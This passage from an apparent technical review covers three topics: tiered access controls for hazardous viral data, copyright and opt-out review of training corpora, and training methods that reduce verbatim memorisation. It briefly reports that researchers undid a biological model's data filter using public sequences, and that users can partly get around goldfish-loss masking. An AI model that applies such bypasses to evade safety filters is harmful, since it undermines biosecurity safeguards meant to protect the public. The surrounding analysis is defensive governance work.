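| 1 | Sequences and structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed, with logs and download limits |
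| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users prove their identity |
| 3 | Traits of viruses that infect humans | Approval of each use |
| 4 | Variants more dangerous than known natural ones | Screening beforehand |

For the top two levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment. They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only checked results could leave. Health researchers already use such systems for patient records, though not for large AI training runs. The parameters of any model trained on the most hazardous data would have to stay inside the environment.

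Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent board to write the rules, with deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal. They would apply the rules to private companies as well as publicly funded laboratories. The related *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (*Science*, 2026) calls for narrow restrictions that governments regularly reassess. More than 100 researchers have endorsed data controls in general. *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (Axios, 2026) reported that they had endorsed a specific framework, which is more than Bloomfield and colleagues claim.

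The proposal covers only newly created data. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, argues that trying to withdraw data that is already public would probably be futile and could harm useful research. Yassif considers this limitation less serious than it seems, because most of the data that future biological models will need does not exist yet. But Maiwald and colleagues undid their filter using sequences from public databases, so these controls would not have prevented their result.

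How much the controls would achieve depends on which data a model needs. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that functional data, meaning laboratory measurements of what a virus or mutation does, matter most. Such measurements are expensive to produce, so a government could realistically control new ones. But Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that they would have to revise the levels if this worked well enough. The ESM-2 study offers some support for narrow controls, because the models mostly needed data from a viral family to predict that family's proteins well. However, the models partly recovered this ability from non-viral measurements, which counts against narrow controls.

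Restrictions could also slow the response to an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises this concern about the early days of that outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues propose lifting the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. Someone would still have to decide when an outbreak had become significant, which could delay sharing in the first weeks, when it matters most. Data released in an emergency would also stay public afterwards.

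Access controls therefore make most sense for new functional data on the few virus families that could cause a pandemic. They can do little when anyone can undo a model's data filtering with sequences that are already public.

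## Reviewing a corpus for copyrighted, licensed and trade-secret text

Text corpora rarely record who owns a document or what uses the owner allows, so a developer reviewing a corpus for intellectual property spends most of the effort finding out where the documents came from.

### Why a classifier cannot read copyright status

Copyright begins when an author writes down an original text, even if the author does not register the work or add a notice. It therefore covers most of the recent writing on the web, including forum posts and product reviews, and a classifier that flagged copyrighted text would flag nearly everything.

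Whether a developer may use a text depends on facts that the text does not contain. Agatha Christie published *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* in 1926, and its US copyright has expired. In the European Union, copyright lasts for 70 years after the author's death. Christie died in 1976, so the novel remains under copyright there until the end of 2046. Permission also depends on who is using the text. A licence that forbids commercial use may allow a university, but not a company, to train on an article.

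The law on training also differs between countries. In the EU, developers may mine any text they can lawfully access unless the rights holder has reserved this use "by machine-readable means" (Lawenda, 2026, *Who sets the consent signal?*). The United States has no equivalent rule, and its courts decide case by case whether training is fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's permission.

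Software can narrow the search by finding licence notices or pages that look like chapters of a novel. Someone then has to check the source.

### Recording where each dataset came from

Developers usually build a corpus from existing datasets, many of which contain older datasets. The first step is to trace each dataset to its origin and record its version, collection date, stated licence and, where possible, the web address of every document. Without the addresses, the developer cannot apply opt-outs or answer removal requests.

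*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) describes a review of this kind for a family of open models from Swiss universities. When a medical or satellite-image collection combined several sources, the team approved sources individually instead of relying on the collection's overall licence. It excluded material restricted to research or non-commercial use. Some image datasets gave only the address of a hosting service, which does not identify a picture's owner, so the team recorded that it could not check those images for opt-outs.

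A collection's licence can mislead because it may cover only the collection, not the texts in it. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of FineWeb, a large web corpus with an open licence that leaves copyright in the web pages with their writers. Kandpal and colleagues also warn of "license laundering", in which somebody redistributes a work under a licence they had no right to grant. They rejected several popular datasets because they could not be confident that the licence information came from the copyright holders.

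For their own corpus, the researchers searched 52 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for pages with a Creative Commons notice. Many of these notices applied only to a photograph on the page, so they manually checked the 1,000 websites that supplied the most text and kept those where the licence covered everything. They also chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand. Checking every document this way would take too long, so many projects rely on trusted institutions. *The German Commons* (2025) names government agencies, libraries, museums and Wikimedia as typical providers.

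### Pirate libraries and *Bartz v. Anthropic*

Pirate libraries distribute books without a valid licence, and their collections have reached AI developers through public datasets. Books3, a collection of torrented books, was part of The Pile, a widely used training corpus that later went offline, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). Books3 was also part of the RedPajama corpus. A developer who blocks only the pirate websites would miss these copies, so the review has to check the component list of every dataset.

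Pirated books tempt developers because they contain long, well-edited prose. *Stacked from One* (2026) compared language models given further training with and without Books3, a collection of pirated books, and found that the models trained without it predicted text less well.

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024. In summer 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training chatbots on copyrighted books was not illegal, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites. Alsup preliminarily approved a settlement that September, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Anthropic will pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. Authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the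 books. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) calls the settlement the largest known in a US copyright case and reports that the judge rejected objections that it was too small.

A settlement does not bind other courts, and another judge may disagree with Alsup about training. But the problem in his ruling was how Anthropic got the books. Filtering them out just before training would not have undone the download, so developers should check a source before they copy it.

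### Reading licences, with code as the worked case

Code is the easiest kind of text to review for licences because programmers often put a standard licence in the same folder as their work. A typical check has five steps:

1. Software collects the licence file at the top of a code repository, any others in its subfolders, and notices at the start of individual files.
2. It compares each one with a library of standard licences, allowing for small changes such as the owner's name.
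3. It assigns a licence to every file. A notice in the file itself takes priority over one in its folder, which takes priority over one for the whole repository.
4. The developer decides which licences to accept. Permissive licences, such as MIT, allow almost any use if copies keep the copyright notice. Copyleft licences, such as the GPL, require anyone who distributes a derived program to do so on the same terms. If there is no licence, the author keeps all rights, even though anyone can read the code.
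5. The developer records the version and date, because owners sometimes change licences.

A licence check fails when the licence in the folder is wrong. A programmer may paste a GPL file into an MIT project and delete its licence notice, or upload an employer's private code with an open licence attached. To catch this, the AI developer has to compare files across repositories and find out which copy came first.

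Even when text is correctly licensed, a model's output may not meet the licence's terms. An MIT licence requires copies to keep the copyright notice, and a model that reproduces a long function will usually leave it out. Kandpal and colleagues note that crediting authors is fairly easy when redistributing a dataset, but tracing a model's output back to the text that influenced it is still a research problem.

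Developers also disagree about share-alike licences, which are the Creative Commons version of copyleft. The Common Pile includes share-alike text, such as Wikipedia and StackExchange. KL3M, an earlier corpus, excludes it and as a result consists almost entirely of government documents. Xu and colleagues excluded the share-alike parts of their image and audio collections. The disagreement will probably continue until courts decide whether a model counts as an adaptation of its training text.

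### Opt-outs and their gaps

Most web pages have no open licence. A developer who wants to use them can at least leave out those whose owners object. Owners usually signal this in robots.txt, a file at the top level of a website that lists which pages each crawler, or automated visitor, may read. A site can, for example, exclude GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, and still admit search engines.

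Crawlers normally read a site's robots.txt file on the day they visit, so an opt-out added in 2026 does not affect copies made in 2020. *Apertus* (2025) applied opt-outs retroactively. Its developers took the million English-language websites and the million non-English websites that supplied the most text, and checked their robots.txt files as of January 2025 for rules against AI crawlers. If a site had such a rule, they deleted its pages from all the crawls between 2013 and 2024. If they could not obtain a site's file, they treated its text as usable. This filtering removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the non-English tokens.

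That last choice greatly affects how much data remains. Xu and colleagues extended the filter to a collection of web images. Excluding sites known to have opted out, which treats every other site as permitting use, removed about 2% of the collection. Keeping only images from sites in their robots.txt database would have removed about 96%.

Robots.txt also has several weaknesses as a record of what authors want:

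- **The wrong person may control it.** Whoever runs the website writes the file, and a freelance journalist or a novelist whose work appears there may have no say. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) adds that page redirects can wipe out a stated preference.
- **It names crawlers.** Among the sites in five European countries that opted out this way, Lawenda found that only 18% to 53% also blocked Common Crawl. A developer that downloads Common Crawl would get text from the rest even though they had blocked other AI crawlers.
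- **It offers few choices.** *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (2024) points out that an owner cannot use it to allow only non-commercial models, for instance.
- **Nothing enforces it.** The large study *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) found that automated visitors obey some rules and ignore others.

Lawenda also examined who sets opt-out signals. In October 2026, a crawler visited about 3.4 million sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany. Between 0.70% and 3.82% had opted out, depending on the country. In the Czech Republic, 78% of opt-outs came from the default settings of web platforms and hosting companies. When a company switched the opt-out on by default, 60% to 95% of its sites had one, compared with at most 2.1% when owners had to switch it on. Many opt-outs therefore reflect the decision of a platform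 or hosting company, and many sites without one probably belong to people who never thought about it.

Courts may have to decide whether a default setting counts as the rights holder's reservation, but a developer has little reason to look for exceptions, because honouring all these signals removes only a small part of the web. Developers should also look for newer signals, such as Content Signals, a line in robots.txt that sites can use to refuse AI training without naming a crawler. In the Czech and Slovak data, these were more common than rules against named crawlers. Opt-outs written only in a site's terms of service are rare. Even in Germany, where two-thirds of sites link to their terms, Lawenda estimates that including these opt-outs would raise the total by about 5%.

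### Lists of works and removal requests

After checking sources, a developer can search the corpus for particular works. Searching for titles, authors and ISBNs is quick, but it confuses a novel with its reviews. A more reliable method compares runs of words. If G(w) is the set of n-grams in a protected work and G(d) the set in a document, then the share of the work that appears in the document is:

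containment = |G(w) ∩ G(d)| / |G(w)|

A complete copy scores close to 1, even inside a much longer anthology. A review that quotes 300 words from a 90,000-word novel scores about 0.003, so a developer who also wants to find quotations has to look for any long matching passage. Choosing n is a compromise because short n-grams match common phrases, while 50-word n-grams miss a copy in which somebody changed one word in every 40.

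A developer cannot search a corpus for every copyrighted work, because no complete list of works exists. Publishers have catalogues of books, but nobody keeps a register of blog posts. The developer also needs the text of each work, and may have no right to hold a copy. Publishers could instead supply hashes, which are short codes that software calculates from each n-gram in a book. The developer could then find matches without having the book.

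Removing a website from a corpus can leave copies of its text on other sites. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) removed opted-out websites from FineWeb-Edu, an educational web corpus, and then searched for 50-grams from the *New York Times*'s website. The share of documents containing a match fell by only a quarter, from 0.354% to 0.267%. Many of the remaining matches were *Times* text that other sites had republished. The remaining matches for the health news site Medical Xpress were text that it had itself republished from elsewhere, so a match alone does not show which document is the original.

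Checking a document's licence does not rule out copyrighted text inside it. Kandpal and colleagues warn that a public-domain government report may quote a book that is still in copyright. Copyright usually covers translations too, but they are harder to find because they share almost no n-grams with the original. Software that compares meaning across languages could find some, but it would also match two reporters' independent accounts of the same event, which do not infringe copyright.

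Rights holders find some of the works the developer missed, and the EU Code commits its signatories to accept their complaints. To handle a complaint properly, the developer has to confirm that the complainant represents the owner, search for copies of the work at other web addresses, and delete them from every stored version of the corpus. It also has to add the work to a block list, or the next crawl will collect it again. Registries that developers can search, such as Spawning AI's Do Not Train Registry, could save authors from writing to every company separately.

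Deleting a work from a corpus does not change a model already trained on it. The work's owner may have to wait for the next model or ask for other safeguards, such as an output filter.

### Trade secrets

Under US and EU law, a trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. It could be a recipe, a customer list or the source code of a trading program. Owners do not publish lists of their secrets, so a developer has nothing to match a corpus against.

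The source of a document is usually the best clue that it contains trade secrets. Criminals publish files stolen from companies that refuse to pay a ransom, and employees sometimes post internal documents on public websites by mistake. Developers can block known leak sites in the same way as pirate libraries. They can also search for markings such as "company confidential" or "internal use only", but this produces many false alarms because companies put similar words in ordinary email footers. The search also misses many real secrets, such as a spreadsheet of prices, because they have no marking.

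Credentials, such as passwords and the keys that let one program use another, are easier to find. Secret-scanning tools such as Gitleaks and TruffleHog look for known formats, since many services issue keys with a fixed length and opening characters. Scanners can also look for strings that seem random, by calculating their entropy:

H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of the string made up of character c. The word "password" scores 2.75 bits per character, while a random key of 40 letters and digits scores close to 5. The test misses memorable passwords and flags harmless strings, such as the codes that identify versions of a file.

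A developer can replace a credential with a placeholder and keep the rest of the document. The training data for the first Apertus models has placeholders for email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers, except in code and mathematics, where the search patterns matched too much harmless text. Credentials often appear in code, so a code scanner should rely mainly on the exact formats of known keys.

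Leaked internal code looks like any other code, so often only the company that wrote it can recognise it. That company may be reluctant to give an AI developer a list of what to look for.

A paraphrase of a trade secret does as much harm as the original document, so the developer also has to find discussions of the leak. This is worth doing early because information stops being a trade secret once it is generally known.

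### Customer data used for fine-tuning

Private text can also enter a model after pretraining, when a company fine-tunes it on customers' contracts, support messages or code. The company knows where this material came from, but the customer may have given it permission only to store the material, not to train on it. The files may also contain other people's secrets, such as a supplier's price list that the customer promised to keep confidential.

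Before fine-tuning on a customer's files, the developer should check that the contract allows training, scan the files for credentials and confidentiality markings, and ask the customer about third-party material. It should also avoid training one shared model on several customers' data, because the model could reveal one company's prices to a competitor. Training a separate adapter for each customer, with access controls, is safer. If a customer leaves, the developer can delete that customer's adapter without changing the underlying model. Roland and colleagues built modular models on a similar idea.

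### What it costs to respect opt-outs

Fan and colleagues use the term "data compliance gap" for the performance a model loses when its developers respect opt-outs. To measure it, they trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. One model used the full FineWeb-Edu dataset, and another used a version that left out sites that had opted out by January 2025 and had 8% fewer tokens. For a third, they also removed 1,158 news publishers.

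The models averaged 42.5%, 42.8% and 42.6% on ten general benchmarks. The second model's 0.3-point lead over the first comes entirely from one benchmark, a test of what pronouns refer to. Without that test, the second model would trail the first by 0.3 points, so the gap is close to zero either way. However, the researchers saw some loss of accuracy on questions about facts from tables and lists, and on questions designed to mislead.

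They also looked at medicine, where several large publishers have opted out. They took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of compliant text and trained it on another 100 billion, once with the missing medical pages and once without. Adding the pages raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on a set of health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. In a shorter experiment, the biomedical research score did not improve. A developer building a medical model may therefore want to buy licences from those publishers, but the evidence that it needs them is weak.

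Larger models have been trained on compliant data, but nobody has trained non-compliant versions for comparison. Xu and colleagues compared the Apertus 1.5 models, before chat training, with others of similar size. The last column shows the average score on six knowledge tests, including MMLU.

| Model | Training data public | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Yes | 62.9% | 43.5% |
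| Marin 8B | Yes | 62.6% | 42.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 60.7% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | No | 76.7% | 60.1% |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | Yes | 67.0% | 47.3% |
| OLMo 3 32B | Yes | 71.4% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | No | 84.9% | 67.7% |

The smaller Apertus model slightly outperforms Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, but both Apertus models are far behind Qwen3.5. Opt-outs probably explain little of that difference. The companies behind the leading models have more computing power and do not publish their data, and the Apertus team suspects that it trained the first 70B model with poor settings.

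### What it costs to use only open licences

A corpus that has been through an opt-out filter still contains many copyrighted pages whose owners never gave permission. The Common Pile contains only public-domain and openly licensed text, about eight terabytes from 30 sources. To compare a cleaned version with other corpora, Kandpal and colleagues trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each.

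The model trained on the Common Pile beat models trained on three earlier openly licensed corpora on every benchmark. Compared with a model trained on FineWeb, a corpus of ordinary web pages, it did better on exam questions and school science but worse on most other tests, especially those of everyday common sense. Openly licensed text includes many patents, court decisions and research papers but few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sport, which seem to be where models learn how people normally behave.

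The researchers then trained Comma, a model with 7 billion parameters, on one trillion tokens. On more than half of the benchmarks, it beat models of the same size trained on the same number of tokens, and it was particularly good at code. The comparison slightly favors Comma, because most of those models date from 2023 and Comma benefited from newer methods of selecting data. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) reports a similar result, in which a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on the Common Pile did best among the open models of its size tested in that paper.

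The larger problem is the amount of text. To train Comma on two trillion tokens, Kandpal and colleagues had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. Qwen3 8B, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most benchmarks. Filtering by opt-outs left enough text to train the first Apertus models on 15 trillion tokens. A developer of large models therefore loses far more text by restricting training to open licences than by respecting opt-outs.

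Some developers try to fill the gap with text written by other models. *MixtureVitae* (2025) combines permissively licensed text with synthetic data, and models trained on it outperform those trained on other permissive datasets by a margin that grows with model size. In *Mimir*, Schneider-Kamp, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemma 4 to write substitutes for datasets they could not use. Their model has only 1.78 billion parameters but averaged 77.8% on seven English benchmarks, compared with 77.1% for Qwen3.5 9B. They trained it mainly on questions, instructions and answers, which probably helped it on tests in the same format. On MMLU, however, it scored 67.4%, compared with 79.5% for Qwen3.5.

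Kandpal and colleagues excluded synthetic text from the Common Pile because it is unsettled whether the output of a model trained on unlicensed material can be freely licensed. Passages the model has memorised could also appear in its output and so reach any model trained on that output. Two audits of Mimir found very little memorised text, which eases the concern about memorisation but doesn't settle the licensing question.

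Developers working in smaller languages have fewer alternatives. *The German Commons* collected 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German, about 1% of what the first Apertus models trained on. Schneider-Kamp and colleagues found so little usable Danish instruction data that they had Gemma translate English examples. They also obtained Danish encyclopedia articles and book descriptions by agreement with the owners. Partly to reduce the risk of verbatim copying, they trained on questions and summaries made from these documents instead of on the documents themselves.

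## Training methods that reduce verbatim memorisation

A corpus still contains protected text after a developer has checked its sources, licences and opt-outs, because owners permitted the use of some works and the review missed others. The developer can change how training uses this text so that the model learns from it but is less likely to reproduce it word for word.

### Why models memorise some passages

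Nicholas Carlini and others showed from 2019 onwards that language models can reproduce training text verbatim. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, credit later studies with identifying duplicated text, model size and length of training as the main causes. Katherine Lee and others found in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) that removing duplicates from the training corpus made models produce memorised text about a tenth as often.

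When a trained model reproduces a sentence, it is hard to tell whether it does so because the sentence is simple or because the training data repeated it. In newer experiments, researchers therefore insert chosen passages into the training data a known number of times. For *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) trained models of three sizes on 83 billion tokens, 2% of them from old books used as substitutes for copyrighted ones. They included groups of 500 book excerpts between 1 and 128 times. To test each model, they gave it the first 50 tokens of an excerpt and measured how far it continued without an error. The table shows the longest exact continuation, with the number of excerpts that reached it in brackets.

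| Parameters | Seen 8 times | 16 times | 32 times | 64 times | 128 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | None | 50 tokens (1) | 3,000 (1) | 5,000 (1) | 7,000 (1) |
| 3 billion | None | 500 tokens (4) | 7,000 (1) | 7,000 (3) | 8,000 (3) |
| 8 billion | 50 tokens (2) | 5,000 (2) | 8,000 (46) | 8,000 (131) | 8,000 (248) |

The largest model reproduced 8,000 tokens (about 6,000 words) of almost half the excerpts it had seen 128 times, while the 3-billion-parameter model did so for three. No model continued an excerpt exactly for even 50 tokens if it had seen that excerpt fewer than eight times. *Position* (2026), a paper on how models change during training, also concludes that verbatim memorisation takes substantial repetition. Apparent exceptions are often templated text that a model can reconstruct from similar documents.

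Corpus size also affects memorisation. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions up to 256 times into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. When the number of copies was the same, the model trained on the larger corpus memorised less on nearly every test. The thresholds in the table would therefore probably be higher for a model trained on trillions of tokens.

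Models also memorise text better when they see it late in training. *Hubble* reports that the finished model had not memorised passages inserted only in the first quarter of training. Inserting them only in the last quarter led to more memorisation than spreading the copies evenly. The paper recommends placing sensitive text early. Annealing may instead place it late, because this final stage uses carefully edited text, much of which is likely to be protected. The evidence from larger models is less clear. *Apertus* reports that book passages from the first 9 trillion tokens seemed more strongly memorised than passages from the next 3 trillion, although the two sets may have differed in difficulty.

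Distinctive wording makes a passage harder to reproduce by chance. The Apertus models scored high for verbatim overlap on tables, recipe lists and contents pages, where a model can follow the pattern without having memorised the page. A line from a novel is much harder to guess, so a model that produces it has almost certainly memorised it. A book's fame alone seems to have little effect on memorisation. When the Hubble team inserted passages from popular and unpopular books into the training data equally often, the smaller model memorised both about equally and the larger one memorised slightly more from the popular books. Famous books are probably at greater risk mainly because the web has so many copies of them.

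### Finding and removing duplicates

Deduplication reduces how often a model is trained on the same passage. *DataComp-LM* (2024) describes a two-stage approach that first removes nearly identical documents and then removes passages that recur in otherwise different documents.

Comparing every pair in a corpus of a billion documents would take about 5 × 10¹⁷ comparisons, so the first stage needs a shortcut. It starts from Jaccard similarity, the number of n-grams that two documents share divided by the number that appear in either:

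J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose one website writes "the minister resigned on Monday after the vote" and another writes the same sentence with "Tuesday" in place of "Monday". Each sentence has seven pairs of adjacent words. The two sentences share five of the nine different pairs between them, so J = 5/9, or about 0.56. In an article of 1,000 different words, the same change would leave J at about 0.996.

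MinHash estimates the share of n-grams that two documents have in common without comparing their full texts. A hash function turns each n-gram into a number, and the software keeps the smallest few numbers as the document's signature. Similar documents have similar signatures, so the software can group likely matches and ignore other pairs. Lee and others then counted the edits needed to turn one document in each likely match into the other, and treated pairs with an edit similarity above 0.8 as duplicates.

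The second stage uses a suffix array:

1. The software joins all the documents into one long text.
2. It lists every position in that text as the start of a suffix, which runs from there to the end.
3. It sorts the suffixes alphabetically, which places suffixes with the same opening words next to each other.
4. It compares neighbours. If two of them start with the same long run of tokens, such as 50, that passage occurs at least twice, and the developer can delete the extra copies.

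For example, sorting the suffixes of "a rose is a rose" places "a rose" directly before the full phrase, which reveals the repeated words.

A developer needs both near-duplicate detection and exact substring matching. To build the multilingual dataset described in *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023), researchers first looked for near-duplicates with SimHash, a method related to MinHash. SimHash flagged about 0.7% of documents but wrongly matched some long ones. For documents of more than 6,000 characters, the researchers instead used a suffix array to find exact repeated passages, and found that duplicates made up an average of 21.67% of the data.

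Popular books and lyrics can survive both stages of deduplication. Suppose two fan pages each quote the same 40-word chorus among 400 words of their own. Their Jaccard similarity is about 0.05, so MinHash does not flag them as duplicates. A suffix array would find the chorus if it were identical on both pages, but a different comma or line break in the middle splits it into two matches that may each be too short to count. Novels circulate in several editions, with different page headers, spellings and scanning errors. Reviews and study guides quote the same famous paragraphs at different lengths.

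Deduplication also leaves one copy in the corpus, and the developer may train on it more than once, as Kandpal and colleagues did with some sources for Comma. Deleting that last copy does not always prevent reproduction either. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) cites earlier research in which models completed passages even though researchers had removed every exact copy from the training data. In the paper's own replication, many of the memorised passages were software licences and other boilerplate, which a model can piece together from near-copies. A model is less likely to be able to do this with a paragraph that appears in only one novel.

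### The goldfish loss

A developer can also leave the text in place and stop the model from learning any long passage in full. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, proposed doing this by ignoring some of the model's predictions during training. If the mask G is 1 for a token that counts and 0 for a token that does not, the goldfish loss for a text of L tokens is:

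loss = −(1/|G|) Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here |G| is the number of tokens included in the loss. The model still reads every token as context, as it does in the loss masking that Rathi and Radford used for medical text, but it is never trained to predict the masked ones. When it later tries to reproduce the passage, it has to guess each masked token, and one wrong guess usually makes the rest of its output diverge from the original.

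The gaps must fall in the same places every time the passage appears, or the model would eventually learn every token from one copy or another. The software therefore hashes the preceding *h* tokens and masks the next token if the result falls in the lowest 1/*k* of possible values, so the same words produce the same gaps on every website.

Hans and colleagues illustrate the effect with a model that predicts each memorised token with a probability of 0.999. It would reproduce 256 tokens in a row 77% of the time. If training masks one token in three and the model guesses the masked tokens correctly 95% of the time, the figure drops to about 1%. Over 16 tokens, it drops only from 98% to 75%, so the model would still often reproduce short quotations.

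"Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!" tests a method that masks some tokens, leaving them out of the training loss. In an extreme test, a 7-billion-parameter model made 100 passes over the same 100 Wikipedia articles. It memorised 84 of them exactly with ordinary training, but none when one token in four was masked. In a second test, 1.1-billion-parameter models were trained on 20 billion tokens, including 2,000 Wikipedia passages that appeared 50 times each. With one token in three or four masked, the models' overlap with these passages was mostly no greater than that of a model that had never seen them.

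Models trained with the goldfish loss still learned facts. Adding Wikipedia to the training data improved scores on one question-answering benchmark just as much with the goldfish loss as without it, and scores on the other benchmarks showed no systematic decline. This makes the method suitable for protecting copyrighted text but useless for keeping CBRN information out of a model. Its main drawback is that it needs more training text. With one token in four masked, a model needs 26.7 billion tokens of text to practise predicting as many tokens as an ordinary model does with 20 billion.

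The Apertus developers used the goldfish loss throughout pretraining for their released 8- and 70-billion-parameter models. They masked only 2% of tokens, chosen by hashing the preceding 50 tokens, which increases the training text needed by about 2%. To test for memorisation, they included book passages in the corpus up to 128 times and measured ROUGE-L, the share of the original's words that appear in the same order in the output, with or without gaps. With prompts of up to 5,000 tokens, both models scored about 0.18, the same as for unrelated books.

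The goldfish loss may not fully explain this. In the calculation above, masking 2% of tokens would still let the model reproduce 256 tokens 60% of the time. If it guessed the masked tokens correctly only half the time, which is more realistic for literary prose, the figure would be about 2%. The Apertus corpus was also about 180 times larger than the one in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, so 128 copies made up a far smaller share of it. Separating the two effects would require training an Apertus model with the ordinary loss.

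The method failed on famous texts. Of 10,672 test passages, 22 scored 0.7 or higher, and all came from works that appear many times on the web, including Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution. A different line break or split word changes the hash and moves the gaps, so a model can learn from one copy the tokens hidden in another. With a 50-token window, one changed token can move the gaps for the next 50 tokens. Hans and colleagues recommend cleaning up such small differences before hashing, and used a window of 13 tokens. With a much shorter window of seven tokens, a model might never learn to finish the phrase "the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power".

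Determined users can sometimes get around the masked tokens by searching through many possible continuations. Masking one token in three resisted this attack, but sparser masking was less effective. The method also doesn't hide which texts the developer used, because most tokens still count toward the training loss. In the 2024 experiments, a statistical test could identify well over half of the training passages while wrongly flagging only one unseen passage in a thousand.

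For Apertus 1.5, the developers kept the same settings and extended the masking to image and audio tokens.

### Differential privacy

The goldfish loss comes with no guarantee. Differential privacy does, by limiting how much any single training example can affect the finished model. If D and D′ are two datasets that differ in one example, and S is any set of possible models, then:

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

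A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ allows for a small chance that the guarantee fails. In the usual method, the training algorithm caps each example's influence on the parameters and adds random noise. The noise makes the model less capable, and the method takes a lot of computation, especially for large models. Hans and colleagues note that pretraining on non-sensitive text first makes the method more practical.

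Differential privacy's guarantee suits a medical record that appears once, but it weakens with each training sequence a text fills. A 90,000-word novel fills about 30 sequences of 4,096 tokens. If ε is 1 for a single sequence, that sequence can make a given outcome at most 2.7 times as likely (ignoring δ). For 30 sequences, the limit is e³⁰, or about 10 trillion, which offers no protection. Further copies of the novel weaken the guarantee even more.

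A developer could treat a whole novel as one training example, but would first have to find every copy and quotation of it, which deduplication fails to do. Differential privacy also limits what a model can learn from any one source, including its facts.

### Masking surprising text

Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Surprise Masking*, choose the tokens to mask by how unexpected they are. Their method, developed at OpenAI, needs a public reference model that has not seen the private data:

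1. The reference model reads each training document, and the software calculates its average loss over short overlapping windows, typically of four tokens.
2. The software marks windows with a loss above a threshold. A password or account number scores high because nobody could predict it.
3. It masks tokens that fall in several marked windows, along with exact repeats of the same text elsewhere.
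4. The new model trains on the document but ignores its predictions of the masked tokens.

The researchers fine-tuned a 20-billion-parameter model on synthetic code containing 100 private values, each appearing in 100 conversations. They then gave the model about the first three-quarters of each value and sampled 128 continuations. Without masking, they approximately recovered 66.3% of the values. With the strongest masking, they recovered 2.3%, and the model still learned the coding tasks. The goldfish loss also reduced recovery, but made the model much worse at the tasks. OpenAI's filter for personal information left most values recoverable.

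This makes the method promising for companies that fine-tune on customers' code, but poorly suited to books. A public reference model may already have memorised a famous novel, in which case the method would flag nothing in it. In a new novel, it would flag unusual names and striking phrases, which are also what the developer wants the model to learn from. The researchers did not test it on books, and they warn that it can mask useful but unfamiliar text. It did worse than the best specialised scanners when used to delete credentials from a dataset.

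### Training a finished model not to recite

The methods above must be applied before the model learns the text. A developer with a finished model can still train it to decline requests for long passages, by rewarding answers that summarise a book or quote a sentence and penalising answers that copy it. The passage stays in the parameters, however, and a prompt unlike those in training may still elicit it. Further training can also undo this training. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) found that fine-tuning on one novelist's works revived recall of other authors' books.

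Unlearning is meant to go further and remove memorised text from the model. The simplest form trains the model to predict the unwanted passage badly, while also training it on ordinary text, which is supposed to preserve its other abilities. To unlearn a whole novel, the developer needs the full text and has to decide what the model should keep. If the model loses the information about who the characters are, it can no longer discuss the book, even though copyright allows such discussion.

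Zhang and colleagues compared more than 20 ways of reducing memorisation in very small test models. One common unlearning method cut the share of memorised sequences in an arithmetic model from 35% to below 1%, but accuracy fell from 97% to 27%. BalSub, which finds and removes the parameters responsible for memorised text, reduced memorisation almost as much and kept accuracy at 92%. But on a 6.9-billion-parameter language model, BalSub reduced the share of test sequences memorised only from 89% to 87%. These tests used short sequences, and a famous novel quoted thousands of times online would presumably be harder to unlearn.

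### Intervening while the model runs

Zhang and colleagues instead leave the parameters alone and change the model's activations at selected tokens. They first compare the model's predictions with those of a reference model that has seen the test passages less often. Both will expect "is" after "Alice's phone number", but only the model that memorised the number will be confident about the digits. From such tokens, the method calculates a direction *u* in the activations that signals recall and a direction *v* that makes the memorised token less likely. While the model generates text, the software checks each activation *h* and corrects it only if the signal exceeds a threshold:

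h′ = h − β(u · h)v, if |u · h| > threshold

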